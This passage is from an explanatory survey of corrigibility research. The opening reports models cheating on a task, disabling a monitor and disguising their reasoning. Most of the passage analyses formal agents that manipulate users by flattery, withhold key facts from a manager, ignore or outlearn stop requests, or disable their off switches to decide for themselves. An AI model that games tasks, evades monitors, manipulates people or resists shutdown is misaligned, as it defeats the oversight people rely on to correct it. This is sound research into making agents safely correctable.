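| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 46.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 1.7% | 0% |

Under the third prompt, the models still cheated at about the same rate, between 86 and 97 per cent of the time, so they still did the task. They disabled the monitor less often, but this is little evidence about the transformation, because the prompt told them not to disable it and they mostly complied.

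Only Kimi-K2.5 disguised its reasoning often enough to show a change. It did so slightly more often when it had the command to disable the monitor, even though it usually disabled the monitor as well. In theory, being able to disable the monitor without penalty should remove any reason to evade it in other ways. Kimi-K2.5 stopped disguising its reasoning only under the third prompt, which also dropped the words about not getting caught. A fourth prompt that dropped those words and told the model to leave the monitor on would show how much of the effect came from the "as though" instruction.

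## Whether an agent that ignores its influence still manipulates

The designs described so far try to remove an agent's reason for influencing the stop request. The agent may still influence it if an action it takes for another reward also affects the person making the request. Carey and Everitt give a small example where utility indifference and causal indifference both fail this way. The agent manipulates the human, obeys every request, and leaves the human worse off than shutting down would have.

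### Flattery that pays

Suppose a chatbot can flatter its users. Flattered users buy more, and some of them also stay in conversations that do them no good. Carey and Everitt leave the kind of manipulation open, but their example has the same structure:

- L is whether the user is better off continuing (1) or stopping (0), with even odds.
- D1 is whether the chatbot manipulates the user.
- ε is whether the user is susceptible, again with even odds.
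- H = L or (D1 and ε). Without manipulation H = L, but a susceptible user who has been manipulated never asks the chatbot to stop.
- D2 is the chatbot's response, and S = D2.
- U = S(4L − 3). Continuing is worth +1 to a user with L=1 and −3 to a user with L=0, and stopping is worth 0.
- The chatbot's reward is R₁ = γD1 + S if no request comes and βR₀ if one does, where R₀ = −S. Both γ and β are positive.

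These formulas correct Carey and Everitt's published figure, which has H = L and (D1 or ε), and U = S(3L − 4). Under the printed formulas, continuing would harm every user, and some users would ask to stop against their own wishes. Swapping "and" with "or", and the 3 with the 4, matches the paper's description and gives its reported expected utility of −1/4.

A utility-indifferent chatbot chooses D1 to maximize E[R₁ | H=1], and a causally indifferent one maximizes E[R₁ | do(H=1)] + βE[R₀ | do(H=0)]. Manipulation adds γ in both cases and carries no penalty, so both chatbots manipulate and then obey. With γ = 0.1 and β = 1, the causally indifferent chatbot compares its options as follows.

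| Policy | Chatbot's score | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the user alone and obey | 1 | **0.5** |
| Manipulate and obey | **1.1** | −0.25 |
| Manipulate and never stop | 0.1 | −1 |

Under the chosen policy, half the users want to continue and gain 1. A quarter want to stop and do so. The remaining quarter would have stopped without the flattery, and they lose 3 each, so the average payoff is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The chatbot is obedient, and it is cautious because stopping it does no harm. It is not vigilant, because a quarter of users don't ask it to stop when they should.

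The size of γ makes no difference to this result. A chatbot that earned only a millionth of a unit from flattery would behave the same way. But the result does depend on how susceptible the users are. If flattery keeps a fraction q of the unhappy users from leaving, the expected utility is 0.5 − 1.5q, which is worse than shutdown only when q is above one third.

### What the chatbot intends

This chatbot has no instrumental control incentive over the request, because the model it plans with has no arrow from D1 to H, so in that model it cannot gain anything by influencing H. One might hope a test of intention would be stricter, since the second criterion of corrigibility forbids *attempts* to manipulate.

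*The Reasons that Agents Act* illustrates its definition of intention with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were sure of getting the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that he will, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

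Formally, an agent that follows policy π intends an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set of outcomes Y for which some alternative policy π′ satisfies

E[U | π] ≤ E[U with Y as π would have set it | π′].

In other words, the alternative would be at least as good if the agent got these outcomes anyway. The definition guarantees each outcome only in certain settings of the model's random terms, and the agent intends the outcome only in those settings. The set of outcomes and the sets of settings must be small enough that no smaller sets would satisfy the inequality. This excludes side effects, which would otherwise count as intended whenever they accompanied something the agent wanted.

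The definition covers a single decision, so we can treat the chatbot's obedience as fixed and ask only why it flatters. We can compare it with an ordinary chatbot that also always obeys, but earns 1 for each conversation that actually continues, plus 0.1 for the extra sales from flattery. The ordinary chatbot flatters too, because flattery raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.85.

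| Guaranteed if the chatbot does not flatter | Ordinary chatbot | Causally indifferent chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| As few stop requests as with flattery | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| The extra sales | 0.6 | **1.1** |
| Both | **0.85** | 1.1 |
| *Score with flattery, for comparison* | *0.85* | *1.1* |

The ordinary chatbot would give up flattery only if it could have both the sales and the absence of requests without it, so it intends both. It intends to prevent requests only when the user is susceptible to flattery and would otherwise have left. The indifferent chatbot would give up flattery if it could have the sales without it, so the absence of requests is a side effect, like Alice's car. Yet the two chatbots behave identically toward every user, and the users lose the same amount.

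*The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that the incentive test and the intention test share the same graphical criterion, which is why they agree. Removing the arrow from D1 to H therefore removes both the incentive and the intention.

An earlier definition, from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner in 2018, leads to the same conclusion. Under it, an agent has an *intention to influence* the variables that gave it a reason for its policy, and Carey and Everitt note that indifference methods remove this intention too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define an intention to *bring about* a particular outcome of a variable. The agent must intend to influence the variable, and the outcome must be the best of those possible under its policy.

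*The Reasons that Agents Act* shows that this second definition can misidentify what an agent intends. Suppose a recommender system shows addictive videos to keep people watching, and a few viewers fall asleep with the app running, which gives the system its highest reward. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends viewers to "watch" only by falling asleep, which it cannot influence, and does not intend them to watch because of the videos, even though it chose the videos for that reason. Under the newer definition, the system intends viewers to watch because of the videos, but does not intend them to fall asleep. This definition also implies that agents never intend outcomes they believe they cannot affect.

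Lawyers also recognize *indirect intent*, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone wants. Bob would meet this definition. Whether the chatbot would depends on whether one considers a single conversation or many, since flattery keeps only half the unhappy users from leaving but is practically certain to keep some over a thousand conversations.

### Testing intention from the outside

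The formal definition requires knowing the agent's beliefs, its utility function and the policies it could have followed instead, which developers rarely know for a trained system. *The Reasons that Agents Act* therefore adds a behavioral version, under which an agent intended an outcome if the agent acts differently when that outcome and the others in a minimal set are guaranteed. The two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such guarantee and gives up a policy once the policy no longer benefits it.

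The paper applies the behavioral test to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A user who thinks they are having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. If the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 gave its first answer in order to get the user an ambulance.

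Another case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions so that the user would learn to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence alerted it to what it was translating. Changing a prompt to guarantee one outcome usually changes other things too.

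The ordinary chatbot could also pass by luck. If a tester guaranteed that users would stay, for instance by fixing the length of each session, the chatbot would keep flattering them because flattery still earns 0.85 compared with 0.75. The tester might wrongly conclude that the chatbot never flattered users to keep them. To get the right answer, the tester has to guarantee the sales as well. *The Reasons that Agents Act* acknowledges that checking every relevant set of outcomes is infeasible in practice.

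### Intention, incentive and vigilance compared

Vigilance requires only that people request a stop when they should, regardless of the agent's reasons for acting. The indifferent chatbot therefore fails this test. Some agents that would fail an intention test also pass it.

| The chatbot's conduct | Intends to influence the request | Users stay vigilant |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters for sales, and some users stay as a result | No | No |
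| Flatters so that users will stay | Yes | No |
| Explains the drawbacks so that the right users will leave | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves users to decide for themselves | No | Yes |

The chatbot that explains the drawbacks intends to influence the request, but this would not ordinarily be called manipulation. A rule against all such intentions would forbid an agent from warning its principal. A definition of manipulation therefore needs something besides intention, such as deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. Vigilance, by contrast, is too permissive, because it allows manipulation that leaves people better off than a shutdown would.

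The tests also require different knowledge.

| Test | What testers need to know |
|---|---|
| Control incentive | A correct causal diagram, including what the agent's objective depends on |
| Intention, formal version | The agent's beliefs, its utility function and its alternatives |
| Intention, behavioral version | A causal model of the situation, and a way to fix outcomes in it |
| Vigilance | What the human sees, and how good continuing and stopping really are for them |

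Developers can often draw the diagram for an objective they designed, but nobody can reliably measure what is truly good for a user. The test that best matches the harm is therefore also the hardest to carry out.

### When indifference is enough

Carey and Everitt state conditions under which each kind of indifference does produce a shutdown instructable agent. In both cases the agent loses k if it has not fully stopped after a request. Utility indifference yields a weakly instructable policy for some large enough k if:

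1. Every first action that is best for the task, given that no request comes, keeps the human vigilant.
2. After any such action, the agent is still able to obey the requests the human actually makes.
3. Both answers remain possible under every policy.
4. Stopping leaves the human with at least the neutral level of utility under every policy.

Causal indifference makes the agent fully instructable as long as some obedient policy exists and the agent's best policies ensure vigilance and caution whenever k is large enough. This is because the agent plans for an imposed request even if no real one would ever come.

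The proof for causal indifference shows how large k has to be. Suppose the task reward always lies between −η and η, and some policy fails to stop with probability p when a request is imposed. That policy scores at most η − kp, while any obedient policy scores at least −η, so the obedient policy scores higher whenever k is greater than 2η/p. Because the model has only finitely many policies, there is always a smallest nonzero chance of failure. If that chance is 1 per cent and η is 10, any k above 2,000 is enough.

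A large penalty ensures obedience, but the human's vigilance has to come from the conditions themselves. One of these is what Carey and Everitt call the *bridging assumption*, that an agent indifferent to the request will leave the human informed enough to make it. The flattering chatbot violates only this condition. It meets the others because it can always obey, both answers are possible with or without flattery, and stopping is never harmful. The user's expected utility still falls from 0.5 to −0.25.

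The assumption would still fail even if γ were zero, because flattering and not flattering would then score the same, and the condition has to hold for every policy tied for best. The condition holds in this example only if flattery lowers the chatbot's score.

The assumption seems most plausible when the agent's work has little to do with its principal's judgment. The manager of a parcel-sorting robot can watch the belts on a camera, and a faster way of sorting parcels is unlikely to change what the manager thinks of a jam. A chatbot works entirely by affecting what the user thinks and feels, and the same user decides when to stop it. The purchasing agent falls in between, because its manager sees the orders but relies on the agent to explain many of them. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that causal indifference gives an agent no reason to keep people properly informed.

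Designers could try to extend the indifference from the request to the user's state of mind, scoring the sales as if the flattery had left the user unmoved. If flattery earns money only by changing how users feel, it would then add nothing to the score. But a good explanation also works by changing what the user thinks. A chatbot that got no credit for changing what users think or feel would have little reason to explain anything well, and it would be hard to distinguish persuading people from informing them in the diagram.

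### Ranking truthfulness above the task

Nayebi rewards the behavior that indifference leaves to chance. The design gives an assistant five separate goals, in order of priority:

1. **Deference.** The assistant scores +1 for waiting for the human's approval and −1 for acting or switching itself off without it.
2. **Access to the off switch.** It loses points for changing the probability that the switch would work.
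3. **Truthfulness.** It scores +1 if every sentence it utters is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses up to 1 point for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved, compared with doing nothing.
5. **The task.** It scores the ordinary usefulness of the result, between −B and B.

The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of the five goals, so their ranking depends entirely on the gaps between the weights. Suppose B is 10 and the smallest possible penalty for impact is 0.5. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval lowers the sum by 2 × 73 = 146, while the lower goals could add at most 145 (84 for truthfulness, 41 for low impact and 20 for the task). A lie lowers the sum by 84 and could add at most 61. The smallest avoidable impact lowers it by 20.5, while the task could add at most 20. Access to the switch needs no separate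 condition, because an assistant that waits leaves the switch alone.

Nayebi proves that in the one-round off-switch game, every optimal policy under such weights waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells no lies and has the least possible impact. Such a policy pursues the task only after meeting these requirements. An assistant that followed it would not give a false compliment to make a sale, so the guarantee is stronger than any that indifference offers.

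Nayebi notes in the proof that a truthful message can leave out crucial information. Suppose the purchasing agent wants approval for an order that is worth 10 under its task goal but would actually cost the company 20. If it reports only that the price is the lowest available, the manager approves nine times in ten. If it adds that nobody has heard of the supplier, the manager approves one time in ten. Both messages are true, and if they have the same measured impact, they score equally on the first four goals. The task goal then decides, and its expected value is 9 if the agent mentions only the price and 1 if it mentions both facts. The agent therefore mentions only the price, and the company expects to lose 18 instead of 2.

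The second goal does not prevent this either, because it protects the switch but not the manager's readiness to use it. If the task goal exactly matched the company's interests, the agent would choose the message that led to the best decision. But Nayebi proposes learning this goal from human feedback, which may reward whatever people approve of. The ranking therefore leaves fewer ways to undermine vigilance but does not guarantee vigilance, which Nayebi's proof of benefit has to assume.

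Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, but only under severe conditions. A change in one round can affect every later one, and the proof allows each later round to shift by up to twice the sum of all the weights. The margin protecting low impact is at most the fourth weight, and the ordering of the weights makes the possible shift more than nine times that weight. With a discount factor of d, the later rounds together count d/(1 − d) times as much as the current one, so the margin can be large enough only if d is below 0.1. A reward two rounds away would then count for less than 1 per cent of its value. Nayebi puts the limit as high as one third, apparently by raising one weight at a time, and suggests clipping the rewards of agents that look further ahead.

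The long version also includes a meter for the gradual loss of human control, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with risky actions. This resembles the slow erosion of a manager's attention more closely than anything in the one-round game. Even if the assistant never violates a safety goal, the proof guarantees only that the meter has at most a 96 per cent chance of passing 0.9 within ten rounds.

### Where causal models of incentives fall short

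According to Carey's thesis, few researchers have used these incentive concepts in practical experiments, partly because designers need to know so much to apply them. A path-specific objective, for example, requires either the system's own causal model or data on how the delicate state would develop without the system's influence. Most leading systems did not plan with explicit causal models when the thesis was written, and the data can be expensive.

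A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt offers some hope, because it implies that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned the causal structure of its surroundings. Carey cautions that real systems cannot cope with every change, so they may have learned only part of that structure. Carey adds that designers may be unable to read or edit what the systems have learned, because it is spread over a vast number of weights.

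Another limitation for safety work, according to Carey, is that the graphical criteria do not measure an incentive's strength. In the chatbot example, the diagram is the same whether flattery traps one unhappy user in ten or nine in ten, although users gain 0.35 on average in the first case and lose 0.85 in the second. Measuring an incentive's strength is difficult for the same reason as measuring path-specific effects. The theorem about robust agents doesn't help, because it shows only that such agents can predict the effects of interventions.

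Carey recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications. The thesis gives the example of getting AI systems to explain their decisions. A diagram can show which observations would change an optimal agent's choice, but some of the remaining questions have little to do with incentives, since an agent that would gain by explaining itself may be unable to.

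## What the agent must believe about the person giving the order

An agent can have two different reasons to stop when asked. In the indifference designs, it treats the request as a fixed outside fact that it has no reason to influence, and it stops because its objective rewards stopping. Alternatively, it can treat the request as evidence of what its principal wants, and stop because it now expects carrying on to do harm. An agent of the second kind, unlike an indifferent one, has a reason to keep its principal informed, because an informed request is better evidence. But it obeys only while it believes that its principal knows something it doesn't.

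### The off-switch game

The case for relying on evidence rests largely on a simple game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human, and it has three options:

- Act at once, bypassing the human.
- Switch itself off, for a utility of 0.
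- Wait, which means announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

When only the manager can see the signs, the purchasing agent must choose between trading at once, switching itself off, and waiting for the manager to decide. An evening's trading is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, so trading at once has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, while switching off is worth 0. If the manager always judges correctly, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent loses nothing when the manager stops it, because that happens only on evenings when trading would have been worth −20.

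Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting beats the best alternative by

Δ = min{E[U | U>0] P(U>0), E[−U | U<0] P(U<0)}.

The first term is the benefit lost by switching off, and the second is the harm risked by acting at once. In the example, they are 6 and 8. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help and might also do harm, however confident it is that the action will help.

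Waiting for the human's choice helps the robot only because that choice depends on U. If the human were a chance event that let the robot continue with a fixed probability p, waiting would be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such an event to a lightning strike. A causally indifferent agent plans as though a chance event determined whether its button is pressed, so it learns nothing about its own conduct from being stopped.

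Thorstad uses the same idea to answer Thornley's theorem that agents will prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown buttons. A dog that finds something disgusting on a walk prefers to eat it unless its owner has said to drop it. Thorstad argues that an urgent request to stop is a credible sign of catastrophe, so an agent that learns from it may likewise come to want to shut down.

### A manager who makes mistakes

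If the manager gives the wrong answer at rate e, on good and bad evenings alike, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e. The next table gives the same calculation for agents more confident of a good evening.

| Agent's confidence | Act at once | Switch off | Wait | Waits if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |

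If the manager is too unreliable, the least confident agent switches itself off and the other two trade without asking. An agent that is 99 per cent confident gains nothing by asking a manager who is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

The same threshold decides whether the agent obeys a request it did not ask for. Suppose an agent with a confidence of 0.9 hears "stop" from a manager who is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Its confidence falls to 0.5, carrying on is worth −5, and it stops. If the manager is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the agent's confidence falls only to 0.69. Carrying on is still worth about 0.8, so it ignores the request.

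An agent that is certain of U will wait only for a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that waiting for a fallible human is never the best choice for a robot with no uncertainty. Sometimes we want an agent not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

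People are more likely to be wrong when little is at stake, and the game can allow for this by letting the human permit the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic human. With β = 5, the manager wrongly stops 12 per cent of good evenings but wrongly allows only 2 per cent of bad ones. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and π(U) is the probability that the human permits the action, the advantage of waiting becomes

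Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction).

A correction here means the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss those corrections would cause if they came at random. The first term offsets this loss and grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decision follows the value of the action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

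Thorstad's argument is stronger when the stakes are high. If the agent is 99.5 per cent sure that an evening is good and a bad one means a loss of 20, it obeys only a manager who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. If the loss is 1,000, it obeys even a manager who errs almost a third of the time. But the agent must give the catastrophe some probability beforehand, because no request will persuade an agent that considers it impossible.

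Designers might try to keep the agent permanently unsure, for instance by making it distrust its own evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this strengthens the agent's reason to wait but makes it less useful, because it becomes worse at choosing what to propose. The loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from.

### Learning to overrule orders

The off-switch game lasts one round, but a real agent takes many orders from the same person and learns from them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that infers what a human wants from a series of orders and then does what seems best. They prove that the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human is fallible, the robot gradually learns what the human wants, until it follows an order only when that is the best thing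 to do. When the human is more erratic, the robot learns more slowly but eventually gains more by disobeying.

Once the robot would do the same thing without the order, the human no longer controls it in any useful sense. This is harmless if the robot has learned the right preferences. But suppose a manager cares about price, delivery and whether a supplier uses child labour, while the purchasing agent's model of the manager includes only price and delivery. When the manager stops a cheap, punctual purchase, the agent interprets this as the manager's mistake.

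Milli and colleagues simulated robots with incorrect models of what a human cares about, using 10 possible actions and a human who cared about 10 features of each. Robots whose models left out some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot a model that is too complex rather than one that is too simple.

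Another proposal is a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking its own model. The test uses a robot that adopts whichever preferences make the person's orders most likely, so it will follow a first order as long as some set of preferences could explain it. If it finds during the trial that it would often have refused a first order, something is probably missing from its model, and it should go on obeying. There is no such simple test for the optimal robot, because its prior beliefs can lead it to refuse a reasonable first order.

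A single order may also not be enough for the agent to identify the person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that when an action is best under two different goals, a robot that sees even a perfectly rational human choose it can't be certain which goal is the true one. For example, a manager who distrusts a supplier would stop a purchase from it, while a manager who is indifferent is equally likely to stop the purchase or let it through. If the agent initially thinks the two kinds of manager are equally likely, a stop request raises its confidence that the manager distrusts the supplier to only two thirds.

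### Fully updated deference

The agent waits because it is uncertain, but it can reduce its uncertainty without its principal's help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that an agent with other sources of information may do better to disable its off switch, learn what it can and then decide for itself.

Suppose the purchasing agent's manager errs 10 per cent of the time, so waiting is worth 6 − 1.4 = 4.6. The agent could instead audit the suppliers itself, at a cost of 0.5, and reach the right verdict 95 per cent of the time. Following the audit is worth 6 − 0.7 − 0.5 = 4.8. After the audit, the agent no longer has any use for the manager's opinion. If the audit finds a problem, the agent switches itself off. If it finds nothing wrong, the agent is 97 per cent sure of a good evening and trades without asking, because it would consult only a manager who erred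 less than 7 per cent of the time.

Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned everything it can about what people want, it has no further reason to defer to them. If its conclusions are right, people lose control but their welfare doesn't suffer. But its conclusions may be wrong because its starting assumptions were wrong, and that is when people most need an off switch.

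In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, an agent maximizes a human's reward while learning what that reward is. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a programming error. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with even odds and only the human knows which. One time in ten, a sign error leads the agent to believe that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

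The faulty agent always takes the risky action, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In 5 per cent of all cases the human loses 50 as a result, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The human can gain at most 2 in the game, so they expect to lose whatever orders they give. Letting them ask for a shutdown after the risky action doesn't help, because the agent was never uncertain about the sign. It treats the request as information about θ, and it calculates that it should carry on whether θ is 0 or 1.

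If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to shut down when told, the human can order the safe action and then stop any agent that disobeys. The human's payoff is then 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth, or 0.9 on average. The fix fails again if the agent can avoid the situation in which the stop instruction works. A large reward for shutting down would remove the agent's reason to avoid that situation, but then the sound agent would shut down too and the human would get nothing.

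Milli and colleagues' proposed trial period doesn't catch every error either. Carey imagines an agent whose model of the world treats two different actions as the same. If one of them is shutting down, the agent may think it is predicting the human's orders perfectly during the trial, then ignore every request to stop afterwards. Carey concludes that designers should want a small, simple shutdown module that they can verify separately, and an agent with a slight incentive to preserve that module even if the rest of its code is wrong. Such an agent would have to treat a shutdown request as more than evidence of what the human wants.

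### When the agent knows things the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, but still assume that the human is rational and that the agent shares the human's goals exactly. They find that the agent should sometimes bypass the human even then.

In the File Deletion Game, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

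| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user learns nothing about the code from the question. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the user can infer from the question that the code is new, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

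Always asking is optimal if the user knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. If the assistant knows everything relevant that the user knows, it never needs to ask. Between these cases, Garber and colleagues find that the assistant can do best to defer less to a better-informed user. In another version of the game, the code is of type A or type B. If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to ask about both types, for an average of 1. If the user can see the full number, the assistant does best to run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which raises the average to 4/3. The user can now refuse type B on the one version where it does damage and allow it on the others. The same answers would block type A on a version where it helps and allow it on the one where it does harm, so the assistant runs type A without asking.

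The natural remedy is for the assistant to describe what it has seen. If it can describe everything, always asking is optimal again. If the length of its message is limited, raising the limit slightly may make it defer less. If users don't consider why the assistant is asking, giving them more information can lower the payoff they share with it, so the assistant may have a reason to withhold information. This undermines the hope that an agent that learns from requests will want a well-informed principal.

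### Agents that don't want to learn, or might mishear

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects to the game's assumptions about rationality. The agent's reason to wait resembles the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead it. An agent may also prefer not to learn if it suspects that it will update badly. Any physical machine has reason to suspect this, because exact updating is too hard to compute in general.

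Neth's other objection assumes only that communication between the human and the agent is imperfect. Suppose an assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Rob mishears Alice's answer at rate e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob will book without asking if the chance of mishearing is just over 1 per cent. A confident agent gains so little from asking that almost any flaw in the exchange can outweigh the gain.

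### When learning values leads to alignment

Shutdown alignment doesn't require obedience, only that the agent stops whenever it should. Carey and Everitt prove that a value-learning agent, one that learns the human's values and maximizes them, is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

1. The agent can tell exactly what the human values from what it observes.
2. Its decision settles whether it shuts down.
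3. The human never asks for a stop when carrying on would be better.
4. The agent knows everything the human knows when deciding whether to ask.

This is mainly because an agent that has all the human's information and can stop can always do at least as well as stopping. If it maximizes the human's utility, stopping it can never look better than letting it continue, given what the human can see. The published proof also uses the third condition, which ensures that the agent never gains by ignoring a real request.

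These conditions describe an agent that needs no correction. By the time it responds, it knows at least as much as the person giving the order, and it uses the request as evidence in reaching its own conclusion. Without a correct model of that person, it can misinterpret the request. Carey and Everitt illustrate this with two models that differ only in how people respond to manipulation.

Suppose a chatbot's user is equally likely to want it to stop, talk about sport or talk about music. Stopping is worth 0 to the user, the topic they want is worth +1, and an unwanted conversation is worth −1. Users who have not been manipulated ask for what they want. Manipulated users in one group ask for the next option on that list, and those in a second group ask for the previous one, wrapping around at the ends. (The published description of the second group is inconsistent, and this version fits the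 reported figures.) The chatbot below believes its user is in the first group, so it manipulates the user and then reverses that group's shift when interpreting the request.

| User wants | First group asks for | Chatbot's response | Second group asks for | Chatbot's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Sport | Stop (0) | Music | Sport (−1) |
| Sport | Music | Sport (+1) | Stop | Music (−1) |
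| Music | Stop | Music (+1) | Sport | Stop (0) |
| Average | | **2/3** | | **−2/3** |

In Carey and Everitt's model, manipulation also brings a small extra benefit, so a chatbot that is sure enough about its users will manipulate them. If it is wrong about which group they belong to, they would be better off if it shut down. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate its users and does what they ask earns 2/3 with either group, so it doesn't need to know which group it has.

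### What each part of instructability requires

Shutdown instructability combines obedience, vigilance and caution, and each calls for different knowledge.

| Condition | What the agent must know | What it need not know |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | What counts as a request, what counts as shutdown, and how to stop everything it has created | Whether the request is wise |
| Vigilance | What the principal sees, how they will respond, and whether stopping would be better on that evidence | What to do once it has stopped |
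| Caution | How well off the principal would be if it stopped after what it has already done | Whether the principal will ask |

The definition concerns behavior, so an agent can meet all three conditions without holding any of these beliefs. But if the agent lacks the knowledge to choose a policy that meets the conditions, its designers need it.

Obedience is the only condition that still holds when the agent is mistaken about the human. An obedient purchasing agent stops whether it thinks the manager is right, careless or drunk. It also stops when the manager is wrong, and so gives up 10 on each good evening that the manager cancels by mistake. Milli and colleagues are right to count this as a loss for an agent that does know better. They still conclude that, for now, designers should make robots err on the side of obedience, because nobody can be sure that a robot's model of people is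 correct.

### Maximizing reward within limits

Carey and Everitt turn the three conditions directly into an algorithm, which they call constrained optimisation. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward E[R], subject to

- P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1 (obedience),
- P(C=0) = 1 (ensured vigilance), and
- E[U₀] ≥ 0 (caution).

C=0 means the principal is vigilant, and U₀ is the principal's utility if an intervention stops the agent. It follows directly from the definition that if any policy meets the constraints, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable one. The purchasing agent's choice might look like this, with made-up rewards.

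| Policy | Reward | Constraint it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Make the supplier records unreadable to anyone else | 12 | Caution |
| Hide the bad signs | 9 | Vigilance |
| Ignore stop requests on good evenings | 7 | Obedience |
| Report plainly and obey | **6** | None |
| Stop every evening | 0 | None |

The reward R does not have to match what the company wants. If the designers overvalued trading, the agent might trade badly, but it would still have to obey, keep the manager vigilant and remain safe to stop. In the value-learning designs, by contrast, a mistake about the reward can remove the agent's reason to obey.

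The weakness is that vigilance and caution refer to U, the principal's true utility. Carey and Everitt note that anyone who could give the agent U could tell it to maximize U, and would hardly need to instruct it. They also accept that an algorithm that needs the correct utility function as an input is not a satisfactory solution, because corrigibility was supposed to protect people from errors in that function.

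Carey and Everitt reply that designers can approximate the constraints without fully knowing U, by using debates between AI advisers, interpretability tools and limits on impact. The definition specifies precisely what these methods should achieve, though Carey and Everitt expect some of them to fall short.

This reply is more convincing for caution than for vigilance. Caution requires only that stopping leaves the principal no worse off than the neutral level. A manager can know that pausing purchases for a night does no harm, even without knowing which orders are best. A penalty on irreversible changes would also discourage the agent from converting the supplier records, whatever those records were worth. Vigilance requires comparing stopping with carrying on in every situation that can arise. Advisers can point out that nobody has heard of a supplier, but somebody still has to judge whether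 that is bad enough to stop the agent.

### An agent that is sure of its goal

The off-switch game suggests that an agent uncertain about its goal will value human oversight. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers how an agent without that uncertainty would view oversight. Clark calls an agent's goal *settled* if the agent sees no value in being overruled, either as evidence about the goal or as a way of correcting its own mistakes in pursuing it. For such an agent, the chance that somebody will intervene is purely a drawback, almost regardless of what the goal is.

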